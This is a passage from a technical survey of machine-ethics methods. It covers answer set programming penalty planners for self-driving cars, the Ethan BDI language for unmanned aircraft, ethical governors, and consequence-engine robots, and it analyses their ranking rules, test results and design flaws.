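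*Complex Optimization in Answer Set Programming* (2011) describes how the solver can use Pareto comparisons instead of its default in such cases. If it compares deaths and cures this way, all three treatments remain, because each treatment that cures more people also kills more.

Hatschka and colleagues tested their method on the video game Pac-man, with norms against eating ghosts. A learning agent had trained on 250 games, and the ASP program filtered out its forbidden moves during 1,000 test games. They compared the results with those of an earlier supervisor by Neufeld and colleagues, which used a different logic:

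| Norm | Measure | Earlier supervisor | ASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat no ghosts | ghosts eaten per 1,000 games | 43 | 31 |
| Eat no ghosts | games won | 90.7% | 91.2% |
| Do not eat the blue ghost | blue ghosts eaten per 1,000 games | 10 | 1 |
| Do not eat the blue ghost | games won | 94.0% | 90.6% |

The ASP program was also faster, averaging under 7 seconds per run compared with about 10. Hatschka and colleagues attribute the lower share of wins in the last row to Pac-man preferring to lose rather than eat a ghost. Some violations remain because two scared ghosts can corner Pac-man so that his only move is to eat one.

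Even this simple game needed many constraints. Eating a ghost is not itself a move, so the programmer has to forbid each move that could bring Pac-man and a scared ghost together, given their positions. A norm such as "see to it that the child stays dry" is even harder, because the agent must also protect the child from other causes of wetness, such as rain.

*2-ASP(Q) programs with weak constraints* (2026) studies the complexity and implementation of weak constraints in an extension of ASP with quantifiers over answer sets. These quantifiers could in principle express a condition like "there is a plan that works whatever the other side does", which is awkward to write in ordinary ASP.

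### Penalties for breaking a policy

An agent on an urgent errand may have to break a rule, so it needs a way to rank violations by severity. *Penalization Framework For Autonomous Agents Using Answer Set Programming* (Tummala, 2023) sketches a program that gives each violation 1 to 3 points and searches for the plan with the lowest total. The paper is a research plan without results, and it leaves open how many points to give an unforeseen violation and whether to switch off an agent that collects too many points.

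In *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, Tummala and Inclezan carry out the plan. They write policies in AOPL, a language for permissions and obligations that Gelfond and Lobo introduced in 2008, and add statements that attach a penalty to a rule. Some rules have exceptions, and the programmer can state which rule overrides which. A Python program translates the policy into ASP. The planner then adds a penalty when the agent does something it is not permitted to do, fails to do something it must do, or does something it must refrain from doing.

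Their main test domain is a small town with a self-driving car. The penalties include:

| Violation | Points |
|---|---|
| Exceeding the speed limit by less than 10 mph, beyond a tolerance of 5 mph | 1 |
| Exceeding it by 10 to 19 mph | 2 |
| Exceeding it by 20 mph or more | 3 |
| Rolling past a stop sign | 2 |
| Entering a "Do not enter" road | 3 |
| Crossing an intersection on a red light | 3 |
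| Not stopping for pedestrians who are crossing | 3 |

The 1-point penalty applies only where the speed limit is below 55 mph. On faster roads the tolerance is 10 mph.

Two weak constraints select the plan, shown here with simpler names:

```
:~ broken(Rule,Step,Points), penalty_level(L). [Points@L,Rule,Step]
:~ duration(Step,Time), time_level(L). [Time@L,Step]
```

The first statement adds the penalty points for each rule that the agent breaks at each step, and the second adds the time that each step takes. The labels `Rule` and `Step` ensure that two violations with the same penalty both count. In normal operation, penalties have level 2 and time has level 1, and these levels swap in an emergency.

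On one trip across the town, the car in emergency mode takes four steps and 30 units of time, and incurs 15 penalty points. It enters a forbidden road and breaks the speed limit by at least 30 mph on every stretch. In normal mode it takes a longer route, waits for a stopped school bus, and finishes in 67 units of time with no penalty points.

The original 3-point scale would let the car drive at pedestrians. The penalty for failing to stop for them is no higher than for speeding, and in an emergency saving any time takes priority over avoiding penalties. Tummala and Inclezan therefore raise the penalty for breaking rules that protect people, for example to 50 points, and add an ordinary constraint that forbids breaking them. If every plan harms someone, the operators can replace this constraint with a weak one at level 3, above both time and the other penalties. The separate level is necessary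 because at a shared level, seventeen 3-point violations would total 51 points and outweigh one violation that endangers a person.

The scale also gives some different speeds the same score. On the last road of the emergency trip, the limit is 25 mph and the car drives at 85. By the published figures, driving at 65 would take the same 5 units of time and incur the same 3 points, so nothing in the ranking favours the slower speed, even though it would be less dangerous to a pedestrian who stepped out unexpectedly.

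This happens because the program ranks broken rules instead of harms. Entering an empty one-way street carries a penalty of 3 points although nobody gets hurt, while a lawful manoeuvre that injures someone carries none. The program minimises harm only to the extent that the penalties reflect it. Tummala and Inclezan chose the point values to illustrate the method, and intend to work with ethicists on better ones.

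They compared their planner with an earlier one by Harders and Inclezan, which in emergencies looks for the plan with the fewest steps and ignores policies. In one scenario, people are crossing at an intersection. The earlier planner drives through in two steps, while the new one stops for them and takes three. The earlier planner also sometimes chose 5 mph on a road with a 25 mph limit, since speed does not change the number of steps.

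The second test domain is a building of nine rooms, with locked doors, fires and contamination, and rules such as "use a key before a badge" and "do not enter a burning room without protective equipment". In all fourteen scenarios the new planner took less than half a second, compared with two to four seconds for the earlier one. In the town, the new planner was slower than the earlier one because it also has to choose a speed for every road. It took about 4 to 6 seconds with six possible speeds and 13 to 19 with eleven, while the earlier planner always took less than 2. After Tummala and Inclezan changed the program to skip policy rules about actions the car cannot physically perform at that moment, these times fell to about 3 seconds with six speeds and 5 to 6 with eleven.

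## Building the ranking into a belief-desire-intention agent

An ASP planner compares complete plans before the agent acts, whereas a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent picks a plan each time one of its goals needs one. To make a BDI agent choose the least harmful plan, a programmer has to change how it selects plans and specify what harm each plan may do.

In 2013, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues presented a prototype of Ethan, a belief-desire-intention (BDI) language for unmanned aircraft, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. They wanted to help regulators certify such aircraft. A regulator can check whether an aircraft's program follows the Rules of the Air, the traffic rules for pilots. But people also expect a human pilot to break those rules when a life depends on it, and an unmanned aircraft will do so only if its programmers have provided for it.

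Arkin's ethical governor blocks any plan that violates its rules. In Ethan, an *ethical concern* such as "do not collide with people" is a soft constraint, which the agent may violate if no better plan is available.

### General concerns and local ones

Dennis and colleagues begin with four general concerns, ranked from most to least serious: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage yourself, and do not damage property. A program can't check these until someone specifies what would violate them in a particular situation. Moving ten metres to the left may injure someone when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air.

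Each phase of flight, such as taxiing or landing, is therefore a separate context with its own list of concrete concerns. Every entry in the list names the context, an outcome that would violate a concern, and a rank. Higher ranks are worse. For an aircraft lining up on a runway, the list is as follows, in simplified notation:

```
E(lineup, damage_own_aircraft,  1)
E(lineup, hit_airport_hardware, 2)
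E(lineup, hit_people,           3)
E(lineup, hit_manned_aircraft,  4)
```

This ranked list is the agent's *ethical policy* for that context. Psychological research gives some support for using a separate list for each context. In *Models for ethical autonomous agents*, Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2017) cite studies suggesting that people share nearly the same values, but that the importance of each value depends strongly on the context.

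A local list is supposed to refine the general one, but this one contradicts it. The general order ranks damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to property, while the local list above ranks damage to airport hardware as worse than damage to the aircraft. The prototype stores only the local lists, so it cannot detect the discrepancy. Correcting it would not change the choice in any of the three test cases below.

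### The changed reasoning cycle

Ethan extends an older BDI language called Gwendolen. Dennis and colleagues assume that the agent's ordinary plans are ethical, because model checking has shown that these plans obey the Rules of the Air. The ranking matters once the ordinary plans run out:

1. The agent carries out the next step of an intention and checks its sensors.
2. When a goal needs a plan, the agent collects the plans whose guards hold and discards any that it has already tried for this goal.
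3. If no plan remains, the agent sends the goal and the relevant concerns to an external planner.
4. The planner returns new plans and labels each with the concerns it may violate.
5. The agent adopts the most ethical of these plans, records that it has tried it, and returns to step 1.

The planner receives the concerns but not their ranks. Dennis and colleagues could have sent the whole policy and let the planner choose, but they preferred to keep the policy private. The prototype replaced the planner with a fixed set of plans written for each test case. The tests therefore cover the choice between labelled plans, but not whether a planner can find good plans or label them correctly.

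In the brake-failure case, the agent turns to the planner because of one rule about its beliefs:

```
all_well :- not brakes_failed.
```

The ordinary plans have `all_well` in their guards, so they become unavailable when the agent learns that the brakes have failed. This check uses default negation, so it carries the same risk as the fire robot's broken camera. If the brake sensor stops reporting, the agent concludes that all is well and never requests alternatives.

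### How Ethan compares two plans

Ethan orders plans by comparing how many concerns each may violate at every rank, starting with the gravest. At the first rank where the counts differ, the plan with fewer violations is better. If the counts never differ, the plans are equally ethical. When every concern has its own rank, we can get the same result by crossing out the concerns that both plans may violate and comparing the gravest one left for each plan.

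The 2013 preprint formally defines one plan as more ethical than another if either of two clauses holds. As printed, clause 1 requires the worse plan to have a concern that outranks every concern in that same plan, which is impossible because no concern outranks itself. The clause presumably should compare that concern with those of the better plan.

This misprint is harmless because clause 2 already covers every case that the correct version of clause 1 would cover. Clause 2 requires the better plan to have fewer concerns at some rank, and each graver concern in the better plan to have "exactly one" counterpart of equal rank in the worse plan. If the worse plan has a concern that outranks everything in the better plan, the better plan has no concerns at that rank or above, so clause 2 holds.

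The words "exactly one" do cause errors when concerns share a rank. For example, a programmer might give each person a separate concern at rank 5 and put a broken window at rank 1:

| Plan A | Plan B | Better plan, counting rank by rank | Result of clause 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit Ann and Bob | Hit Ann and Bob, break a window | A | equal |
| Hit Ann and Bob | Hit Ann, break a window | B | each is better than the other |

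In the first row, plan B has two concerns at rank 5 instead of exactly one, so the clause fails before it checks the window. In the second row, plan B is better because it hits fewer people, but plan A also meets the clause because it breaks no window and plan B has exactly one concern at rank 5. Requiring equal numbers of concerns at every higher rank would fix both rows. The errors do not appear in the three test cases because no plan there violates two concerns of equal rank.

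Dennis's slides, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, later put the order into words. It compares two plans by the most serious concern that each violates and the other does not. The plan with the more serious of these concerns is worse. If they are equally serious, the plan that violates more concerns is worse. *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) repeats this version.

The slides' version gives the same results as counting rank by rank when every concern has its own rank, but the results can differ when concerns share a rank. Suppose one plan hits Ann and breaks two windows (ranks 5, 1 and 1), and another hits Bob and kills a dog (ranks 5 and 3). Counting rank by rank selects the first plan, because no dog dies. The slides' version selects the second, because it violates two concerns instead of three. A programmer who gives two concerns the same rank should check which version the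 code implements.

### Three emergencies

Dennis and colleagues based their test cases on discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. The last column gives the sum of the ranks for comparison, although Ethan does not add them:

| Case | Plan | Ranks of concerns at risk | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake failure | **turn left** | 1, 2 | 3 |
| | turn right | 1, 3 | 4 |
| | continue straight on | 4 | 4 |
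| Erratic intruder | **turn left** (tried first) | 2 | 2 |
| | **return to base** (tried next) | 4 | 4 |
| | emergency landing | 2, 3, 4 | 9 |
| Low fuel | field with power lines | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10 |
| | field with people | 2, 5 | 7 |
| | **empty public road** | 2, 4 | 6 |

In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the ground to the right. Turning either way puts the agent's own aircraft at risk, and turning left could also damage the runway lights. The agent therefore compares the lights, at rank 2, with the person, at rank 3, and turns left.

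If something blocked the left side, the agent would turn right towards the staff member, because a collision with a manned aircraft has a higher rank. A program that added the ranks would find a tie between turning right and going straight.

*Erratic intruder.* Another aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, so the agent turns right, but the intruder stays on a collision course. The agent's only ordinary plan is to turn right again, which it has already tried, so it requests other plans from the planner. Turning left breaks only the rule about turning right, so the agent tries that next. The intruder matches that turn too.

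Two plans remain, returning to base and making an emergency landing, and both risk a collision with an aircraft. The emergency landing also risks hitting objects on the ground and breaks the rule against flying below 500 feet, so the agent returns to base, and this time it avoids a collision.

In the low-fuel case, the aircraft has to land and cannot find a safe site. Landing on the empty road risks damage to critical infrastructure, at rank 4, and breaks the low-flying rule, at rank 2. Landing in the field with power lines has the same two problems, and the aircraft could also hit objects on the ground and damage itself. Landing in the field with people raises the most serious concern in the list, at rank 5. The agent therefore lands on the road.

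This case also shows the danger of adding ranks. If the road were closed, an agent using Ethan's order would choose the power lines, because damaging infrastructure ranks below hitting people. An agent that minimised the sum of the ranks would land among the people, because that option totals 7 and the power lines total 10.

### A listing with its numbers reversed

The ranks for the brake failure run from 1 for the agent's own aircraft to 4 for the manned one. In the preprint's program listing for the same case, the numbers run the other way:

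| Concern | Rank in the text | Rank in the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Damage own aircraft | 1 | 4 |
| Hit airport hardware | 2 | 3 |
| Hit people | 3 | 2 |
| Hit manned aircraft | 4 | 1 |

In the text, a lower number means a less serious violation. With the listing's numbers, turning left risks concerns of rank 4 and 3, turning right risks 4 and 2, and going straight risks only 1. The agent would therefore drive straight at the manned aircraft. Its second choice would be to turn right, towards the staff member, and its last would be to turn left.

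Reading 1 as the most serious rank would fix this case but break the listing for the intruder, which, like the text, uses higher numbers for more serious concerns. The agent would treat a collision with an aircraft as the least serious concern in the list, so it would return to base before it tried turning left.

Dennis and colleagues report that the aircraft turns left, and the later slides show the same result, so the program they ran presumably used a consistent scale. But the agent would have accepted either set of numbers without reporting an error. A programmer could make this mistake easier to spot by writing statements such as `graver(hit_people, hit_airport_hardware)` and having the program compute the ranks from them.

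### What Ethan's ranking leaves out

Ethan records whether a plan may violate a concern, but not how badly. If the aircraft could land in a field with one person or a field with fifty, both plans would risk violating concerns 5 and 2, and the agent would treat them as equally ethical. A programmer could add the concern "do not hit more than ten people" at rank 6, but eleven casualties would still count the same as fifty. A separate concern for each person would let the agent count casualties, but those concerns would share a rank, which clause 2 handles badly.

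The labels also leave out probability. If going straight on had a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the manned aircraft, the planner could still label that plan rank 4. With the left side blocked, the agent would then turn towards the staff member to avoid a collision that almost certainly would not happen.

The order also doesn't depend on how likely a plan is to work, so the agent tries a less harmful but hopeless plan before a more harmful one that would succeed. In the intruder case, each failed turn uses up time while the other aircraft gets closer.

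The agent also depends on the planner for its labels. The runway has lights on both sides, but the planner's label for turning right lists only the aircraft and the staff member. This omission is harmless because adding the lights would only make turning right look worse. But if the label also left out the staff member, turning right would appear to risk only concern 1, while turning left would still appear to risk 1 and 2. The agent would then turn right and might hit the staff member.

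A proof that the agent selects the right plan therefore does not establish whether the labels are true. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, claim only that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". As *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* explains, a BDI agent's beliefs may be partial or inaccurate. A typical agent checks that new sensor information does not contradict its existing beliefs, but a consistent set of beliefs can still omit a person beside the runway.

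Ordinary plans cause a related problem. They have no labels, so the order treats them as violating nothing and places them above every labelled plan. The agent would make a lawful right turn even if something were in the way, unless the programmer had included a check for obstacles in the plan's guard.

### When the context changes

Ethan is built on the assumption that the aircraft is in exactly one context at a time and that its designers have foreseen every context. Dennis and colleagues discuss what happens if contexts overlap. Two contexts might both rank damage to the aircraft at 1, the lesser violation, while one ranks damage to a hangar at 2 and the other ranks blocking a fire engine at 2. The hangar and the fire engine share a number only because each comes second in a list of two, and neither list compares them. An agent in both contexts therefore has only a partial order, so it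 may find no single best plan.

For unforeseen contexts, Dennis and colleagues propose that each place have its own software agent. An aircraft arriving at an unfamiliar airfield would send its general concerns, but not their ranks, to the local agent and receive a list of the outcomes that would violate those concerns there. This works only if both agents interpret the general concerns in the same way, and the preprint leaves the idea for future work.

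In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues later proposed a reasoning cycle that brings in information about the context in logical form. In Dennis's slides, each context has a condition, such as "there is a fire", and a function that updates the agent's ethical settings when the condition holds.

An example in the slides shows why an agent might need this. A smart home assigns a value of 10 to people's safety and −1 each to switching on the lights and making people leave the house. These values are reasonable on an ordinary evening. The home follows the doctrine of double effect, so the total value must be positive and the agent may not intend anything bad. In a fire, leaving the house is the means to safety. Because leaving has a negative value, the home may not intend it and does not evacuate people, even though the value of safety far outweighs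 it.

An update that raised the value of leaving to zero during a fire would solve the problem in daylight. At night, people need the lights to find their way out, but switching them on still has a value of −1. If the home treats every step towards safety as intended, it will still refuse until the programmer changes that value too.

Whatever the context, someone other than the agent writes the policy. Designers might ask the people affected for their values and encode the answers, but Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, do not believe this is enough to guarantee a correct system. People may approve each value in the smart home without noticing that the values together would leave them trapped in a fire.

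### Ranking principles instead of harms

Ethan has one rule for choosing plans and ranks the concerns that the rule uses. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, also start from a BDI agent, but let it hold several rules for choosing and rank the rules themselves. Their agent judges an action in four steps:

1. *Awareness.* The agent forms beliefs about the situation and updates its desires.
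2. *Evaluation.* It works out which actions it can perform and which would satisfy a desire.
3. *Goodness.* It uses values and moral rules to decide which actions are moral. A value entry might state that giving to a poor person is generous, and a moral rule might state that generosity is good or that killing a human is immoral.
4. *Rightness.* It applies ethical principles, which combine what is possible, desired and moral into a verdict on each action. Its preferences among those principles then settle which action to take.

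Separating moral rules from principles lets an agent call an act bad but acceptable. Cointe and colleagues give the example of a starving orphan who steals an apple. The moral rule "stealing is immoral" still applies, but a principle may permit the theft.

They apply the model to the dispute between Kant and Constant that Ganascia programmed, but allow the person hiding the friend to refuse to answer. That person's moral rules are to prevent murders and not to lie, and their desire is to avoid trouble with the murderer. Three principles give these verdicts:

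| Answer | Some moral rule or desire supports it | No moral rule forbids it | Doctrine of double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | passes | fails | passes |
| Lie | passes | fails | fails |
| Refuse to answer | passes | passes | passes |

If the agent ranks its principles lexicographically, with double effect first and the rule against forbidden acts second, it refuses to answer. Telling the truth also passes double effect but fails the second principle.

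The agent's preferences among principles cannot correct a questionable verdict from one of them. Cointe and colleagues give no derivation for their verdict that telling the truth passes double effect, although it helps the murderer find the friend. If the agent could not refuse, telling the truth would pass every principle that lying passes and one more, so the agent would betray the friend however these principles were ordered. Refusing passes all three tests, even though the murderer threatens to kill anyone who does not cooperate.

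### Robin Hood's preferences

Cointe and colleagues also wrote a demonstration in ASP about Robin Hood, who can give, steal, tax, court someone or wait. He wants to court Marian and to steal from the rich. He holds that generosity to the poor is moral, and Paul is the only poor person he knows of.

Robin has six principles in order of preference. The top one requires an action to be possible, desired and moral. No action meets it, because he does not desire to give and none of the actions he desires is an act of generosity to the poor. Giving to Paul is the only action that meets the second principle, so he gives to Paul. If we swap the second and third principles but keep his beliefs, desires and moral rules the same, Robin no longer gives to Paul. He may instead court Marian or steal from Prince John or Peter, which rank equally.

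The model also lets agents judge one another. Robin sees Little John give money to Peter, whom Robin believes to be rich. Robin does not consider giving to Peter right, so he judges Little John unethical. But Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. When the program substitutes those beliefs for Robin's, Robin judges the same gift ethical. Similarly, an agent that sees another cause harm may blame the other's ranking of harms when the other was acting on different information.

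When Robin judges others without knowing their beliefs, he calls them ethical only if they do exactly what he would consider right for himself, so he would call Little John unethical even for waiting. Cointe and colleagues acknowledge that the model has no degrees of rightness, and want later versions to measure how far an action is from being right or good. They also limit the model to single actions over a short period, whereas Ethan labels whole plans.

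A programmer could use this model as a least-harm rule by replacing "moral" and "immoral" with several grades of badness, which the model allows, and adding a principle that selects the least bad action. The agent would then need rankings of both harms and principles.

### Separate reasoners and an arbiter

Different harms may require different kinds of evidence. To predict a collision, a robot may need a model of how objects move, but to recognise a breach of privacy, it may need to know who is in the room and what they have agreed to. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, therefore propose an arbiter that receives evidence from several specialised reasoners, each responsible for one ethical feature. They also argue that ethical reasoning often has to work in real time and that people must be able to inspect and verify it.

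Cardoso and co-authors built a general ethical governor for BDI agents in *Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI* (2022). It has three kinds of agent: evidential reasoners, an arbiter and an execution agent, all written in Jason, the AgentSpeak interpreter. They used it in two case studies, one making decisions by utilitarianism and the other by deontic logic, so the same structure can support different ethical theories. Dennis's slides illustrate this structure with four reasoners, for safety, dignity, privacy and politeness, all reporting to one arbiter.

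A care robot that hears a fall behind a bathroom door could use those four reasoners. It can enter at once or knock and wait for a minute, and the reasoners might report these problems:

| Option | Safety | Dignity | Privacy | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter at once | none | problem | problem | problem |
| Knock and wait | problem | none | none | none |

If the arbiter uses Ethan's plan order with safety as the gravest concern, the robot enters at once. If the arbiter counts problems, the robot waits, because waiting has one problem and entering has three. If the arbiter adds up weights, with 5 for safety and 1 for each of the others, the robot enters, because entering totals 3 and waiting totals 5. With a weight of 2 for safety, waiting totals only 2, so the robot waits.

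Counting problems also makes the decision depend on how the designers divide the work among reasoners. The problems with entering all arise because someone opens the door on a person who may be undressed. If the designers had combined dignity, privacy and politeness in one reasoner, entering would have had one problem and the options would have tied. Ethan's order is less sensitive to this division, because a single problem at the highest rank outweighs any number of lower-ranked problems.

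Keeping the reasoners separate makes the governor easier to change. An engineer can improve the privacy reasoner without rewriting the safety reasoner, and can replace the arbiter's rule without changing either. However, the arbiter does not consider a harm that no reasoner reports. The four reasoners in the slides do not include one for property, so a robot that used only these would not count a broken door as a harm unless one of them reported it.

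The slides contrast governors with "global" systems, in which every decision is ethical. A governor only has to guide or restrict the rest of the program, so designers can add it to a robot that already works. Ethan similarly uses ordinary plans for routine flying. Cointe and colleagues also designed their judgment process as a module for existing agents, but it evaluates every action the agent considers.

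### BDI checks in agents built on generative models

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) applies the BDI structure to agents that use generative models. These agents' beliefs are what they hold in memory about the world, and their intentions are structured plans or tool calls waiting to run. An *adoption filter* decides whether a goal becomes an intention, for example after a feasibility check or with a person's approval. An *execution monitor* checks whether the situation still supports an intention the agent has started, and a *reconsideration policy* sets how often the agent replans.

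A least-harm rule would fit naturally in the adoption filter, since it compares plans before the agent commits to one. Ethan also has a simple execution monitor, which detects when a plan has not worked. But Ethan's published cycle does not recheck the labels while a plan is running. If the staff member beside the runway walked across to the left after the aircraft began to turn, the plan's labels would still cover only the aircraft and the lights.

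Checking the labels continuously would catch that change, but the aircraft might then switch back and forth as the person moved. BDI agents normally keep an intention while its conditions hold, partly to avoid such switching. A programmer could require a new plan only when the running plan gains a more serious concern than any in its original labels. The staff member, at rank 3, would then interrupt the left turn, but a second row of lights, at rank 2, would not.

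## Predicting harms by simulation and deciding under uncertainty

Ethan relies on an external planner to predict what its plans may do. A robot that moves among people has to make its own predictions, and quickly. It can do this by trying out each action in a simulator of itself and its surroundings, then comparing the results before it acts. *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) presents a consequence engine that works this way.

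### The consequence engine

The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and blocks actions instead of proposing them. Robohub, a robotics website, describes a version that uses an open-source simulator and can try out about 30 possible next actions every half second.

In the main example, a person is walking towards a hole. For each action, the engine predicts what will happen to the robot and to the person, and scores each of them: 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. It then applies this rule:

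```
IF the human is equally safe whatever the robot does
THEN allow the actions that are safe for the robot
ELSE allow the actions with the lowest score for the human
```

Suppose the robot has three options:

| Action | Robot's score | Human's score |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on to its target | 0 | 10 |
| Move into the person's path | 4 | 4 |
| Drive into the hole | 10 | 10 |

The human's scores differ, so the engine allows only the second action. The robot normally avoids collisions, but here a collision does less harm than a fall. If the human were too far away to reach, every action would score 10 for the human, who would then be "equally safe" under all of them, and the robot would protect itself.

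When the human's scores differ, the robot's scores don't affect the choice. A robot would therefore drive into the hole if that were the only way to spare someone a collision.

Winfield and his co-authors tested the engine on an e-puck, a small wheeled robot, with other e-pucks as the "humans". These headed for the hole but swerved to avoid collisions, so the robot could save them by getting in their way. The robot never fell into the hole. With one human, it succeeded every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The result depended on noise, which human moved first, and whether the robot had time to reach both.

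*On internal models part 2 ethical robot* (Winfield, 2014) shows a run in which the robot dithers and saves neither. The rule probably contributed, because it does not favor a rescue that the robot has already begun. If two people are in equal danger and the engine keeps reassessing them, small movements can reverse its choice repeatedly. BDI agents avoid some of this by keeping an intention once they have adopted it.

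Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) explain in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* that the program on the robots scored each action with a weighted sum and took the action with the highest score, rather than using the if-then rule directly. The sum covered progress towards the target, danger to the robot, danger to the humans, and how close the action would bring the robot to them. The designers chose weights that produced the same priorities as the rule.

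Winfield calls the robot "minimally ethical" and does not claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical in any formal sense. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* argues that starting with consequences is practical because a simulator can estimate them, while it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or has virtues.

### Humans first, then the robot

The 2015 paper also rewrites the engine in a small declarative language, so that a model checker can examine it. The programmer supplies a severity for each outcome and a list of groups in order of precedence, in this case humans and then robots. The engine works through the list:

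1. For each action, it adds up the severities of everything predicted to happen to humans, and keeps only the actions with the lowest total.
2. Among those actions, it does the same for robots.
3. The ordinary controller picks from whatever is left. In the tests, it took the action that brought the robot closest to its goal.

This is a lexicographic order between groups and a weighted sum within each group. Dennis and colleagues add the scores within a group so that harming several people counts for more than harming one. But the scores of 4 and 10 come from an example with one person, where they only had to be in the right order. Suppose the robot can stop a man from falling into the hole only by pushing through a group of bystanders and colliding with each of them:

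| Bystanders in the way | Score if it pushes through | Score if it stays put | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 10 | it saves the man |
| 3 | 12 | 10 | the man falls |

Three collisions with people count as worse than one fall, so the robot lets the man fall. If up to 20 people might be in the way, a fall would need a score above 80 to always count as worse than the collisions.

The paper also describes other limits. In the language, no harm to the robot can outweigh even a slight harm to a human, although it may be acceptable for a robot to pass too close to someone if it would otherwise be destroyed. An outcome is also equally bad in every context, which would not work in a home, where privacy sometimes conflicts with the need to report a problem. The engine's choices can only be as good as its simulator's predictions, and someone else has to set the priorities.

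The engine also looks only one action ahead, and this affected its test. The test used a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. The robot and two humans started along one side. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The first human never fell in, but the second did with a probability of about 72%.

The robot could not tell that anyone was in danger until someone had moved, so it first moved to the safe square nearest its goal, in the far corner. Each action it took was the least harmful by its own predictions, but the first move left it unable to reach the second human, because the hole lay between them and the robot could travel only in straight lines.

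### A BDI reasoner on a walking robot

A later architecture by Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) still combined its predictions into one number for each action. Such numbers make a decision hard to explain, so Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), replaced them with explicit BDI rules. They wrote the rules in Python, using a library they had developed, and ran them on a NAO, a small humanoid robot. About once a second, the robot does the following:

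1. The ordinary controller suggests tasks, such as walking to object A or object B.
2. A simulator predicts the paths of the robot and the human. It assumes that the human walks straight towards the nearest object in that direction and does not know which objects are dangerous.
3. If every suggested task lets the human get too close to danger, a planner adds three more. Each sends the robot to a point on the human's path: the first that it can reach in time, and two further along.
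4. The BDI rules compare all the tasks and select the best.
5. A recorder logs the predictions, the rules used and the reasons for the choice.

The planner matters because a component that can only block actions cannot rescue anyone unless the controller's options happen to include a rescue. In the 2014 robot, the controller had to include every square of the arena as a possible destination.

The rules follow Asimov's laws in strict order. They rank tasks first by how close each leaves the human to danger, then by how well it obeys a human command, and then by how close the robot comes to danger. Bremner and colleagues chose these laws as a familiar test case and do not recommend them.

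A strict order over distances would normally let one centimetre of extra safety for the human override everything else. To prevent this, each comparison has a threshold. If two tasks both keep the human at least 1.5 metres from danger, they tie, and the agent uses the next law to choose between them. Otherwise, it chooses the task that keeps the human farther from danger.

The printed definition of this comparison is reversed. In the paper's notation, it ranks a task that leaves the human inside the threshold above one that keeps the human outside it. The robot behaved correctly in the trials, so its program presumably used the correct comparison.

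In the experiments, a second NAO played the human and walked at half the robot's speed. Object A was dangerous and object B was safe:

| Test | Human walks to | Robot's objective | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect itself | nowhere | A | went to B |
| Obey | nowhere | A, by command | went to A |
| Save the human | A | B | stopped the human, then went to B |
| Save the human and obey | A | A, by command | stopped the human, then went to A |
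| Save the human, with an extra rule | A | B | waited in the human's path, then went to B |

In the third test, only two of the five tasks kept the human safe. Both brought the robot closer to the dangerous object than its own threshold allowed, and it chose the one further from it. The robot misjudged the travel times, so it reached the human from the side, but constant replanning made up for the error.

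The extra rule in the last test deals with such errors. When the human is still far from danger, the rule favours the task that gives the robot the longest wait before the human arrives. With this rule, the robot stood directly in the human's path, but much closer to the dangerous object. Bremner and colleagues also reduced the danger threshold to one metre for this test, so the change in position may not be due to the rule alone.

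The paper reports one representative trial for each test and no success rates, so we can't compare the system's reliability with the e-pucks' success rates of 58% and 9%. None of the tests had two humans in danger, the case in which the e-pucks did poorly. The paper's formal proofs cover the choice among tasks, not whether the simulator predicts correctly.

### A certain injury or a small risk of death

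All these robots predict one outcome for each action. If a prediction is wrong, they can only detect the error and replan, which does not help if the first mistake is fatal. Ethan, at the other extreme, treats any risk of a violation as a violation. To distinguish likely harms from remote ones, an agent needs probabilities and a rule for using them.

Suppose a heavy trolley is rolling towards a patient. A hospital robot can push her aside, which will certainly break her arm, or it can grab the trolley's brake. If the brake works, she is unhurt. If it fails, the trolley kills her. As in the earlier rescue example, let a broken arm count 20 and a death 400. Three rules can decide:

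- *Expected harm* multiplies each harm by its probability and adds up the results. Pushing always scores 20, and braking scores 400 times the chance that the brake fails.
- *Worst case* compares only the worst thing that could happen under each action, as the worst-consequence rule does.
- *Probability threshold* ignores any harm less likely than a fixed limit, here 1%, and treats the rest as certain.

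| Chance that the brake fails | Expected harm of braking | Expected harm | Worst case | Threshold of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | push | push | push |
| 2% | 8 | brake | push | push |
| 0.5% | 2 | brake | push | brake |
| One in a billion | 0.0000004 | brake | push | brake |

Under the worst-case rule, the agent breaks the patient's arm even in the last row. The rule needs no probabilities, which is an advantage when nobody knows them, but it selects the same action whether the brake is unreliable or almost perfect.

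A robot that minimizes expected harm changes its choice when the risk of death crosses 5%, because the weight of an arm injury (20) is 5% of the weight of a death (400). The weights therefore determine which risks the robot takes, as well as how many arm injuries equal a death. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* objects to a scale on which an injury counts −10 and a death −100, because ten injuries would then be as bad as a death. The same scale also makes a certain injury as bad as a 10% chance of death.

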